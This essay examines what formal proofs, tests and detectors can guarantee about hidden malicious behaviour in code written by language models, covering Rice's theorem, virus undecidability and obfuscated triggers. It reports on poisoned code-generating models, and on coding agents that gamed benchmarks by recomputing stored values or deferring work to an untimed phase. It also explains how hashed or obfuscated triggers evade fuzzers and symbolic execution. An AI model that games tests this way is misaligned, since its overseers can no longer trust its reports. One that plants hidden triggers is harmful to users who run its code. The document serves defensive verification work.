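# What formal guarantees about detecting malicious code can promise

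## Formal guarantees, malicious programs and the parts of a claim

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program behaves as someone requires. The proof shows step by step that the program meets a requirement, written in a precise logical language, in every run the requirement covers, including cases nobody thought to test. For decades this was mostly a research activity. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called it a bit of a fringe pursuit, while citing a verified operating system kernel, C compiler and cryptographic protocol stack. That has changed because language models now write a large share of new code, much of which no person reads closely, and have also become good at writing formal proofs. Code review is bad at determining whether a program written by a language model hides something harmful, which raises the question of whether a proof can rule it out.

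### Why a model-written program might hide harm

A *model-written program* is one whose code a language model produced, whether or not a person has read it. It can contain honest mistakes like any other program, but the model's training data could also introduce more systematic hidden harm. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 planted documents gave models of every size a hidden response to a chosen phrase, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The response was gibberish, chosen because it is easy to measure, so the experiment does not show how many documents it would take to make a model write malicious code. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting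 Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, study poisoned models that suggest insecure code where a clean model suggests safe code, and a casual reader would find nothing odd in either.

An attacker could also compromise the service through which customers reach the model, instead of the training data. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) gives both routes as reasons to want proofs. De Moura created Lean, a programming language in which people also write machine-checked proofs, so he has a stake in the answer, but he makes a fair argument that a determined adversary can study a test suite and plant flaws that it will not catch.

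Code can also be harmful without anyone intending it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, which was irrelevant to the task. A second language model graded the code, with 91% accuracy on a sample that a person had also scored. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage anyone. It suspects a side effect of training for political conformity, but admits that it cannot tell.

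A *trigger* is the input or condition that starts hidden behaviour. For DeepSeek-R1, the trigger was in the prompt, and once the model had written the code, the flaw was there for every user and every run. A program can also contain its own trigger, which takes effect only when the program runs and receives the right input. Hidden behaviour of this second kind is much harder to find by testing the program.

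### Intent and the property that replaces it

The US government defines malicious code as software "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system (reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*). Whether software meets this definition depends on the author's intent and the owner's permission, neither of which is in the code. Suppose two developers deliver byte-for-byte identical programs, but one wants to spy on customers and the other forgot to remove a debugging aid. Any analysis of the code must give both programs the same verdict, since it receives the same input. The security firm Veracode (2007) said in its conference slides that no program can determine the intent of application logic.

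Even if they knew the author's intentions, people would disagree about whether some programs are malicious. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages. It may be malware, an ad blocker doing what the machine's owner wants, or a nuisance that the owner knowingly accepted in exchange for something else. Evans avoids this problem by instead defining a virus as a program that, when run, copies its own code into another program. He concedes that this definition leaves out many other malicious things a program could do, but a given program either meets it or doesn't, whatever anyone intended. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, similarly had to define "backdoor", a term that researchers and journalists had used for years without a rigorous definition.

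Every formal claim about malicious code, openly or not, replaces "malicious" with a *property*, a precise statement about a program's behaviour that is either true or false of it. Harmless programs that violate the property will fail the check, and malicious programs that satisfy it will pass. Finding a property whose violation reliably indicates harm is itself a hard problem.

### A compressor that writes a second file

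Suppose a language model has written a file compressor. The user names an input file and an output file, and the program should read the first, write a compressed version to the second, and access no other file. The program does this, but it also compares every eight consecutive bytes of the input with a constant in its own code. If it finds a match, it writes another file. Only one of the 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) possible values triggers this.

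When a computer runs a program it passes through a sequence of states, and the record of the steps, inputs and outputs of one run is a *trace*. A program that accepts many inputs has many possible traces. Clarkson and Schneider (2008), in *Hyperproperties*, use the standard mathematical form, in which a property P is a set of traces, the acceptable ones, and a program whose possible traces form the set T satisfies P exactly when T ⊆ P. One of their examples is the policy that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. The corresponding policy for the compressor is

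OneOutput = { t : for every step i, if t[i] writes to a file, that file is the named output }.

The subset sign requires every trace of the program to be in the set, so a single trace outside it, however rare, makes the program fail. The compressor has such traces, namely all those whose input contains the trigger. It does satisfy the *round trip* property, which requires that decompressing the output gives back the original input, because the compressed file is always correct, with or without the second file beside it. A harmless compressor that keeps a temporary file while it works would also fail OneOutput, which is again a consequence of the swap.

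Some requirements cannot be expressed as a set of traces. Clarkson and Schneider's main example is the rule that the actions of users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance see. One trace is not enough to check this rule, because whether the trace is acceptable depends on what low-clearance users would have seen in another run without the high-clearance users' commands. Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements hyperproperties. The looser sense of "property", any precise statement that is true or false of a program, covers both kinds.

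A *specification* is a formal statement of the properties that a program must have. Much software has none, and this matters more when a language model writes the code. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes asking three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function that adds one to an integer into Python. All three produced the obvious line. But C does not define what happens when the sum exceeds the largest integer the type can hold, while Python just returns a bigger number. Whether the translation is correct depends on what the original programmer wanted in that case, which a specification would record but the C code does not.

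### Passed tests, analyses and checked proofs

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it gives information about one trace. If the compressor passes a thousand tests, we know that it behaved properly in those thousand runs. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) gives a short C program full of memory errors that occur only when it is started with exactly 42 arguments. A test suite that never tries 42 arguments will miss them, and so does a standard compiler with its warnings switched on. The book repeats Edsger Dijkstra's observation that tests can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain.

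A proof uses the text of the program and the rules of its language to reach a conclusion about all the traces together. For instance, it might show that if a loop has handled the first n bytes correctly, it will also handle the next one correctly, so the result holds for files of every length. A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a *proof checker* tests every step and accepts the proof only if they all pass. The core of the checker, called the kernel, can be small; de Moura puts it at a few thousand lines. Even an untrusted language model can write the proof, because a wrong step fails the check whatever its source.

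The best illustration happens to be a compressor. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude convert zlib, a very widely used C compression library, into Lean. The converted version passed zlib's existing test suite. De Moura writes that this confirmed the two versions behave equivalently, which is generous, since it confirmed that they agree on the inputs in the suite. Claude then proved a theorem: for every byte sequence *data* smaller than 1 GiB, and every compression level,

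decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

No amount of testing could cover that many inputs, but the theorem covers only the round trip. It relates two functions on sequences of bytes, and doesn't cover which files a finished program opens around those functions. De Moura also writes that a proof cannot be gamed, because it covers all inputs by construction. He is right about the inputs, but an adversary who knows that the customer will ask only for the round trip doesn't need to game the proof, because he can supply a valid one and keep the second file.

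Writing a proof for each program takes effort, even if a machine does it, so many tools instead analyse programs automatically and answer pass or fail. How far to trust the answer depends on whether the analysis is sound and whether it is complete, which lecture notes from the University of Oregon define as the two directions of one implication. An analysis A is *sound* for a property P if A(p) = pass implies that program p has P, so it never passes a program that lacks P. It is *complete* if the reverse implication holds, so it passes every program that has P. Neither is enough alone, because a tool can be sound by failing every program, which makes it useless, or complete by passing every program, which is worse for someone worried about hidden behaviour. Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, rules out an automatic analysis that always finishes and is both sound and complete for all programs,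 for any interesting property of their behaviour.

Møller and Schwartzbach point out that people call a verification tool "sound" if it misses no errors of the kind it looks for, but call an automated testing tool "sound" if every error it reports is genuine. A sound testing tool may therefore miss any number of errors, and a buyer who reads the word in product literature and thinks of verification will wrongly assume that it misses none.

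### The five parts of a claim

A complete claim about a program states the property, the programs covered, the inputs or steps covered, the error allowed, and the trusted base. If one of these is missing, readers tend to assume the most generous value for it. For example, the Lean website (2026) summarizes the zlib experiment by saying that the AI "proved the code correct". "Correct" here refers to the round trip and a few related theorems, but a reader who had not seen the formal statement could easily take it to mean more.

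A guarantee may cover a single program, as with zlib, or every program that a tool accepts. In the second case, it can have serious exceptions. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that they knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that did not deliberately mishandle some feature of the language. For example, a JavaScript analyser may assume that `eval`, a command that runs a piece of text as code, does nothing. Such a tool is sound only for programs without `eval`, and very few large JavaScript programs avoid it. This compromise is tolerable for ordinary bug-hunting but poor against a hostile author, who can choose to use the features that the tool mishandles.

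A guarantee that holds only up to a stated limit, such as an input size or a number of steps, is a *bounded guarantee*. The 1 GiB in the zlib theorem is such a limit, and de Moura explains it as a by-product of how Claude built the proof. By June 2026 the theorem on Lean's website let the caller choose the maximum size, so it covers an input of any length if the caller sets the maximum high enough. Other limits can matter much more. A check of the compressor on every possible input of up to seven bytes would give a true result but miss the second file, because the trigger is eight bytes long.

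A proof allows no error. A sound analysis may raise false alarms but may not miss anything it is meant to detect. Measured detectors can make both kinds of error, and their evaluations report how often they do. Yan and colleagues built a scanner that looks for poisoned code-writing models. It was right more than 97% of the time on 117 models, for three kinds of vulnerability that the user must name in advance. This is a good result for those models and vulnerabilities, but it gives no accuracy figure for other kinds of vulnerability, which an attacker could choose instead.

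The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. For the zlib theorem, it includes the kernel that checked the proof, the compiler that turns Lean code into machine instructions, and the computer that runs them. Programmers can shrink parts of it, for example by checking the proof with more than one kernel. Lean's website lists several independent kernels, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. If a bug in one kernel let a false proof through, another kernel would probably reject it. A second kernel does not protect against a faulty compiler, however, because kernels check the proof and not the machine code that the user runs.

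## Rice's theorem: what it rules out and what it leaves possible

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program can ever write to a file it should leave alone. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the same is true of every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The theorem depends on conditions that loose statements of it omit, so it is easy to quote too broadly.

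### The exact statement

Write φ_p for the function that a program p computes, so that φ_p(x) is the output of p on input x, or has no value if p runs forever on x. Let S be a set of programs, such as all those with some property. S depends only on behaviour if it never separates two programs that compute the same function:

if φ_p = φ_q, then p ∈ S exactly when q ∈ S.

Rice's theorem, in its usual modern form, applies to any set S of programs in which membership depends only on behaviour, provided at least one program is in S and at least one is not. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program p, always finish, and always answer correctly whether p is in S. Computer scientists call such a question *undecidable*. Rice worked with the set of numbers a program outputs over all its inputs rather than the function it computes, but the idea is the same.

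Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, since two programs that compute the same function can be written differently. A scanner can easily decide whether a program contains the word `eval` or has more than a thousand lines. The theorem also leaves out some questions about what happens when a program runs. For example, we can decide whether a program takes more than a million steps on a given file by running it for a million steps and checking whether it has halted.

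OneOutput, the policy that the compressor may write only to the named output file, falls under Rice's theorem if we count every file a program writes as part of its output. In *Construction of Countably Infinite Programs That Evade Malware/Non-Malware Classification*, Liagkou, Nastou and colleagues (2025) face a similar difficulty, because their definition of malware depends on the internal states a machine passes through and not on its result. They conclude that the theorem does not apply directly to their definition. A direct proof for the compressor avoids the question of whether the theorem applies, and also shows where the impossibility comes from.

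### The proof, using a compressor

The proof starts from the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm answers it for all programs. Evans retells the argument. Suppose an algorithm H always finishes, and H(p) is true exactly when program p stops. Then someone could write this program Q:

if H(Q) is true, loop forever; otherwise stop.

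If H(Q) is true, Q loops forever, and if H(Q) is false, Q stops. H is wrong about Q either way, so H cannot exist.

Now suppose that D is a perfect detector for OneOutput, meaning a sound and complete analysis that always finishes. Take any program P that needs no input, and build a compressor around it that does the following:

1. Compress the input file and write the result to the named output file.
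2. Run P, sending anything it writes to a scratch area in memory.
3. Write a second file.

The compressor reaches step 3 and violates OneOutput exactly when P stops. D therefore passes the compressor exactly when P runs forever, so anyone who had D could solve the halting problem by building the compressor and running D on it, without running P. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so D cannot exist. The scratch area in step 2 is needed because files written by P could otherwise make the compressor violate OneOutput even if P ran forever. Evans's proof that virus detection is undecidable needs the same repair.

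The problem remains even if a detector only needs to work on programs that always finish, on the grounds that a compressor that hangs is suspicious anyway. A small change to the compressor shows why. Step 2 now runs P for only as many steps as the input file has bytes, and step 3 writes the second file only if P has stopped by then. The new compressor finishes on every input. If P stops after a million steps, the compressor writes the second file for every input of a million bytes or more. If P never stops, the compressor never writes the second file, so D would still solve the halting problem. Rice proved the general result that the theorem holds even if we consider only programs that finish on every input. It also holds for just the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly programs in which every loop has a limit fixed before it starts.

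### What a failed search is worth

Although the question is undecidable, a systematic search can confirm that the compressor writes a second file, if it ever does. In round n, the search runs the compressor on the first n possible inputs, shortest first, for n steps each. If some input makes it write a second file, the search will eventually run that input for long enough, and anyone can replay the resulting trace to check. If no input does, the search goes on forever. Stopping early can't rule out a second file, because however long the search has run, some programs misbehave one step later.

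Rice's paper contains both positive and negative results. If a finite amount of output is enough to show that a program has some property, a procedure can list all the programs with that property by running every program in parallel and adding each one to the list when that output appears. But no procedure can list all the programs that never output anything. Similarly, no procedure can confirm every program that satisfies OneOutput, even if it is allowed to run forever on the programs that violate it.

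A detection can therefore be conclusive even though a clean result is not, and if the trigger is well chosen, a clean result may be almost no evidence that the code is safe. At a billion inputs per second, testing all 2^64 values of the compressor's eight-byte trigger would take nearly 600 years. A month-long search that found nothing would have covered about 0.014% of them. Someone who read the code would find the trigger far faster, because the code contains it as a constant.

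The same asymmetry limits proofs. Suppose a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, could prove every true statement of the form "this program satisfies OneOutput" and no false ones. We could then search for a bad trace and a proof at the same time. One search would always succeed, so together they would make a perfect detector, which Rice's theorem rules out. So every formal system that proves no falsehoods leaves some harmless programs without a proof.

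### Viruses and malware

The best-known results about malicious code use similar arguments, and each depends on its own definition of what to detect. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), which reports work from 1984, defines a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen's proof works for any proposed detector D and doesn't need the halting problem. He constructs a program that runs D on itself and infects other files exactly when D's verdict is "not a virus", so any verdict D returns for that program is wrong.

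Cohen's definition does not require a virus to be harmful. One of his examples is a compression virus, which asks the user's permission, compresses a program file to save disk space, and attaches itself so that it can unpack the file when the user runs it. He also points out that a compiler counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

Cohen added that for any particular virus there is a scheme that can detect it, and for any particular scheme there is a virus that can evade it. The virus in his paper marks infected files by putting 1234567 on their first line. A tool can refuse to run any file that begins this way, but this defence fails once the virus's author changes the marker to 123456.

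Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that Cohen overstated what a defender can do here, if detection must produce no false alarms. They define a virus as a set of programs in which each program eventually produces all the others, and to which no program can be added without breaking that condition. This definition covers viruses that change form as they spread. A detector for a virus V must always finish and return "true" for every member of V and for no other program.

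Each copy of their virus, W, begins by running a subroutine on the copy's own text. If the subroutine returns "true", the program exits. Otherwise the program makes a new copy of itself, with a random program in place of the subroutine, and so spreads. The random program could be anything, so for every detector C there is a possible program s whose subroutine is C itself. If C(s) is "true", s exits without spreading, so it is not a virus and C has raised a false alarm. If C(s) is anything else, s spreads, and C has missed a copy of W. (Chess and White also give a version that needs no randomness, in which the copies work through a numbered list of all programs.) They set their result beside Cohen's by changing the order of the quantifiers:

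- Cohen: for every detector A there is a virus V that A does not detect.
- Chess and White: there is a virus V that no detector A detects.

The result still holds even if the detector may return anything for programs that carry some other virus.

Chess and White acknowledge that the practical effect is small. No user would mind if a scanner flagged s, a program that does nothing useful and differs only slightly from one that spreads. They consider these theorems valuable because they let us dismiss, without detailed study, any claim to detect "all possible viruses known and unknown" correctly. I would add that the same applies to claims about malware in general.

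Liagkou and colleagues give a general definition of malware as a machine that reaches one of a chosen set of malicious states when it runs. A machine that contains such a state but never reaches it is not malware. Writing to a second file could be one of these states, so the definition covers the compressor. A proof from the halting problem shows that detecting malware in this sense is also undecidable.

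For any consistent formal system F that is strong enough for arithmetic, they also construct a program that F can neither prove to be malware nor prove not to be malware. The construction resembles the compressor above, but here P is a program that F can prove neither to halt nor to run forever. P in fact runs forever, so the whole program is harmless, but F cannot prove it. They cite an actual example of P for ZFC, the set theory axioms on which mathematics is usually based. It is a machine with 7,910 states, and a later version needs only 1,919. If ZFC is consistent, a compressor that ran this machine before writing its second file would be harmless, but ZFC could not prove it.

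Liagkou and colleagues present such programs as a way to build malware that evades a given scanner. This malware threatens only customers who accept any program the scanner has not proved malicious. A customer who requires a proof of harmlessness would reject the strange compressor, and would lose little by doing so, because although the program is harmless, nobody had a reason to write it.

Another of their theorems states that for any such F there are infinitely many malware programs that F cannot prove to be malware. This holds only if the proof must show that the program misbehaves on every input. Their example runs a routine that takes n² steps on an input of length n, and misbehaves if the step count is n². F cannot prove that the routine always takes fewer than 2^n steps, so it cannot prove that the program misbehaves on every input. But by their own definition a single malicious run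 is enough to make a program malware, and F can verify a single run step by step because it is a finite computation. One test run would therefore expose the program as malware.

### Ways around the theorem

Rice's theorem rules out an analysis that handles every program, works from the program alone, always finishes and is never wrong. The theorem does not apply if the analysis gives up any one of these four properties.

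The usual concession is to let the analysis return "don't know". Conservative analysers work this way, and can be right whenever they pass or fail a program. Such an analysis must return "don't know" for infinitely many programs, because if there were only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers for them would produce a perfect detector. For the same reason, a detector that always gives a definite answer must be wrong about infinitely many programs. Customers also need to know how often a tool will fail on the programs that people actually write, which neither result establishes.

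A tool can also restrict the programs it accepts. If a language has no command for opening files, and the surrounding system gives each program the one file it may write to, then every program in that language satisfies OneOutput and the tool does not need to check for it. But the restriction has to be relevant to the property being checked. The proof language Coq accepts only programs that always finish, which settles the halting problem for them, but it also rejects some programs that would have finished. The modified compressor always finishes too, and that did not make it easier to judge.

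The customer can also ask the program's author for a proof. The theorem concerns algorithms that receive only the program, whereas a proof checker also receives an argument about it. Evans mentions another option, changing a suspicious program (for instance, by redirecting its file writes) instead of trying to judge it.

Finally, the theorem does not apply to individual programs. Rice wrote that no general method can extract any information about the set of numbers a program produces, but he immediately added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The proof about the zlib conversion is one such method. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* overlooks this when it argues that one AI could not reliably learn how another makes decisions by reading its source code. One commenter replied that a program consisting only of `return 0` halts,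 even though the halting problem is undecidable.

### Finite programs can still be too hard

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem is decidable for them. If a machine without outside input returns to an earlier configuration, with the same memory contents and the same next instruction, it will repeat itself forever. We can therefore simulate it until it either stops or repeats a configuration. Evans calculates that a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131072 possible configurations. (He calls this an 81-digit number, but it has more than 39,000 digits.) So although the problem is decidable, it is no easier in practice, and the question becomes how long a decision takes.

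A more realistic version of the problem is to decide whether any input of n bits makes the compressor write a second file within a fixed number of steps. Trying all 2^n inputs gives the answer, but each extra bit doubles the work. A fast general method would be surprising. Suppose the compressor reads the first n bits of the file as true-or-false values, puts them into a logical formula, and writes the second file if the formula is true. Finding the trigger then means finding values that make the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an *NP-complete* problem. Its solutions are quick to check, but a fast way of finding them would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The known methods take exponential time on the worst formulas.

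Spinellis (2003) applied this idea to viruses of limited length. Scanners in practice look for known viruses on a known type of machine, so he asked how hard it is to recognise a known virus that mutates. Each copy of his virus carries a formula with N variables, a counter and a flag. When it reproduces, it tests the combination of values given by its counter, sets the flag if the formula is true, and adds one to the counter, which stops at 2^N. The detector must decide whether a copy with its flag set and its counter at 2^N can descend from the original, whose flag is unset and counter is at zero. It can exactly when some combination of values makes the formula true, so a detector that was both fast and completely reliable would solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

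As with Chess and White's virus, the difficulty disappears if the customer tolerates a few false alarms. Spinellis observes that a scanner could report any file with the virus's general form, whatever the values of its flag and counter, in time proportional to the file's length. Its only false alarms would be for copies that could never arise, because no legitimate program has that form. NP-completeness also concerns only the hardest formulas, and an attacker may well choose an easy one.

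Cryptography gives the attacker something more dependable. In 2017, Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, and Goyal, Koppula and Waters, in *Lockable Obfuscation*, independently proved nearly the same theorem. They had applications in encryption in mind, but the programs they study have exactly the form of a hidden trigger:

CC[f, y, z](x) = z if f(x) = y, and "reject" otherwise.

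Here f is any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently, y is a secret target value and z is a message. In the compressor, f could pick out some bytes of the input file, y could be the trigger, and z could be the contents of the second file. Both papers show how to *obfuscate* such a program, which means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but its text hides how it works.

In the version by Goyal and colleagues, y is random and the analyst does not know it. The theorem states that no efficient algorithm can then tell the obfuscated program from the output of a simulator that receives only the sizes of f and z:

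Obf(f, y, z) ≈ Sim(|f|, |z|).

Wichs and Zirdelis also allow a y that is not uniformly random, as long as it remains sufficiently unpredictable to someone who knows f and z.

The theorem limits malware detection because it applies to both an armed program and a harmless one. In the armed program, f can produce the value y, so a trigger exists. In the harmless one, a function of the same size replaces f, ignores its input and always returns zero. A random y is almost certainly not zero, so this program rejects every input and does nothing. By the theorem, each program is indistinguishable from the same simulator's output, and therefore from the other, so no fast analysis can reliably pass the harmless program and fail the armed one. Unlike NP-completeness, this result holds for typical triggers and not just the worst ones, so an attacker can produce hard cases at will.

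The theorem rests on the *learning with errors* assumption. Let A be a random matrix and s a secret vector, both with whole-number entries modulo some number q, and let e be a vector of small random errors. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm, given A, can tell sA + e from a vector of random numbers. Wichs and Zirdelis relate this assumption to lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard, but nobody has proved it, and a fast algorithm for learning with errors would remove the attacker's guarantee.

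The trigger must also be long and hard to guess. Eight bytes would not be enough, since a million machines that each tested a billion inputs per second could test every value in about five hours. Thirty-two bytes would make that search infeasible. An analyst could still guess a date or a company's name, however long it was.

Obfuscation this strong is not available for every program. Wichs and Zirdelis recall an earlier proof that no method can hide everything about arbitrary programs except their input-output behaviour. Even with such obfuscation, an analyst could see that the compressor contains a large block of unexplained numbers, along with ordinary code that writes a second file if the block ever yields a message. The analyst would have no feasible way to find out whether that code can ever run, but the customer can refuse the compressor anyway, since an honest compressor has no use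 for such a block.

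## What tests and measured detection rates can show

Passing a test suite proves that the program behaved as expected on the inputs tested, but only in the respects the testers checked. Even if a tester's random file happens to contain the compressor's trigger, a test that only compares the decompressed file with the original will still pass. To catch the second file, the test must also check which files changed during the run.

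A test result carries over to a later run only if the program receives the same input again, and "input" here means everything the program can read, including the clock, the machine's name and the network. A program that misbehaves only after 1 January 2028 will pass every test run in 2026, and running more tests on the same day doesn't show how it behaves on other dates.

### The odds of hitting a trigger

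A tester who tries a billion random values per second for a year has only about a 0.17% chance of finding the compressor's eight-byte trigger, because searching all 2^64 possible values at that speed would take nearly 600 years. That speed is realistic because the compressor checks every eight consecutive bytes, so a random one-megabyte file counts as about a million tries. The chance of success depends heavily on the trigger's length. The same tester would find a four-byte trigger after about four seconds on average, but would have less than one chance in 10^22 of finding a sixteen-byte trigger within the year.

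Testers can improve on blind guessing with a coverage-guided *fuzzer*. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. A coverage-guided one also records which branches each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches a new branch, and alters the kept inputs to make more. If the compressor checks its input against the trigger one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch, an input with the right first byte reaches a new branch. The fuzzer keeps that input and alters it until the second byte also matches, and so on. With 256 possible values per byte, finding an eight-byte trigger this way takes about 2,000 well-aimed tries, compared with 2^64 blind ones. Real fuzzers waste many tries on the wrong part of the file, but they still need far fewer than blind guessing would.

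If the compressor instead compares all eight bytes in one machine instruction, the fuzzer can't distinguish an input with seven correct bytes from one with none. Some fuzzers split long comparisons into single bytes, or record the constant in the comparison and copy it into the next input. Either method would find this trigger quickly. An attacker can defeat both by storing only a *hash* of the trigger, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the trigger but infeasible to reverse. The compressor then hashes each group of eight bytes and compares the result with the stored hash. Copying the stored hash into the input doesn't help, because the compressor will hash it again. Splitting the comparison doesn't help either, because an input whose hash is partly right is no closer to the trigger.

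*Symbolic execution* treats the input bytes as unknowns. At each branch, the tool records what the input must satisfy for the program to go one way or the other. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the conditions accumulated along a path. The original compressor writes the second file when eight bytes equal a constant, and a solver finds those bytes almost instantly. For a plain trigger like this, symbolic execution works far better than any amount of random testing.

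Symbolic execution stalls for two reasons. First, a program can have too many paths to explore. Each branch that depends on the input can double the number of paths, so 60 branches in a row can give 2^60 paths, about a billion billion, and a compressor branches on nearly every byte it reads. In practice the tool explores only some of the paths. If it does explore every path up to some input size, the result is a bounded guarantee rather than just a test. Second, the solver may not be able to solve the conditions for following a path. For a hashed trigger, it would have to reverse the hash, and for the obfuscated programs of the previous section, it would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

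A hashed trigger, like an obfuscated one, can still make a careful reader of the code suspicious, because a legitimate compressor doesn't need to compare a cryptographic hash of the user's data with a constant.

### Failure rates and the rule of three

Testers often want a statement about the runs they did not try. Statistics can provide one if the tests are independent random samples of the way people will use the program. Suppose each run fails with probability p. The chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

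(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/N,

where the last step uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. This is the *rule of three*. A thousand tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.3%, because if the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an impractical number of tests. The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is at most one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this for a piece of software would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that no statistical method can demonstrate such a low failure rate, including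 reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers fix bugs.

They also included fault-tolerant software, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system compares their results. The argument for this design assumes that the versions fail independently. A customer who asks three language models for a compressor and compares the outputs makes the same assumption, which is doubtful for models that learned from much of the same public code.

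Specialists in software reliability broadly agree about these limits. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the strictest safety level, even though another part recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

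All of this concerns accidental faults. Hidden behaviour raises a different problem, which more tests do not solve. Let D(x) be the probability that a tester picks input x, and let F be the set of inputs on which the program misbehaves. The rule of three bounds the sum

p = Σ D(x), taken over all x in F.

If the tester feeds the compressor random eight-byte files, p is 2^−64, so any bound the tester reports will be true and very cautious. But an attacker who wants the second file will send the trigger instead of drawing inputs from D, and the compressor will then misbehave with probability 1.

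A weaker form of the bound still holds if the way people use the program changes by a limited amount. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most 3c/N. That may be good enough for a new group of ordinary users. For an attacker who can send any eight-byte file, c is 2^64, so the tester would need more than 3 × 2^64 random tests to get a bound below 1, which is over three times as many as it takes to try every possible file once.

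### A database that did not store its data

Tests can also fail without an attacker, if the code's author can adapt it to the tests. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, built a set of language-model agents called Jitskit that writes key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents repeatedly write a store, test it, measure its speed and revise it. The central test checks whether each read returns the last value written under that key.

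In an early version of Jitskit, the speed suddenly rose about sixfold after about twelve rounds without progress. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the routine that reads values. The test data came from YCSB, a standard benchmark that computes each value from its key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this and built a store that kept a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read. The store returned the right bytes without ever having stored them, so it would have been useless to a customer with real data. Liu and colleagues had chosen key-value stores partly because they thought the correctness check was too simple for an agent to cheat.

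More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because a store that recomputes predictable values would pass them all. In the longest run that Liu and colleagues report, their test suite observed a read after a write up to 1.07 billion times. If all of those reads were correct, the rule of three gives fewer than three wrong reads per billion, but only for data like the benchmark's.

Liu and colleagues propose putting fresh randomness, hidden from the store, into the values on each run, and adding checks such as restarting the store. They recommend a similar remedy for a second shortcut, in which the agent used the keys in another data set directly as positions in an array. This worked because the keys were closely packed whole numbers, but with most other keys the store would have silently returned wrong results. They also added an auditing agent, which reads the code every few rounds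 and writes new tests for any cheating it finds. For comparison, they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without the auditor, and on one workload it postponed part of the store's work until the untimed checking phase.

Accounts of what went wrong differ somewhat. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a paper from largely the same group, blame two gaps: nobody had written down that the store must store the values that clients supply, and the benchmark's predictable values did not represent the real world. They add that a machine-checked proof would have closed neither gap. Ion Stoica, one of the group, presented the case at a workshop and asked the audience whether they would have thought to specify something so obvious. Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), written by someone who works on formal methods, answers that it would be about the first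 thing to write.

The requirement seems to have been there already, since the example specification that Liu and colleagues print requires a read to return the last value written. If this applies to every possible value, the shortcut violates it and no valid proof of it could exist for the agent's store, because 16-byte seeds can stand for at most 2^128 of the 2^800 possible 100-byte values. A proof restricted to the values that YCSB generates could exist, so Krentsel and colleagues are right here that someone has to choose the assumptions well. But the main fault was that the tests checked a good requirement on a very unrepresentative set of values.

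The conversion of zlib into Lean is a useful comparison, because agents have since optimised that code for speed too. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that the agents had to restore the round-trip proof after each change before it could go in. The result compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation. These agents had as much reason to exploit regularities in the benchmark files, but they could not have completed the round-trip proof for a version that worked only on those files.

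*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes keeping the tests away from the agent that writes the software. This makes it harder for the agent to tailor the program to the tests, although it may still recognise a public benchmark like YCSB. Hiding the tests does little against a hidden trigger, because the compressor's author can be confident without seeing them that they don't contain his eight bytes.

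### Detectors and what their error rates leave out

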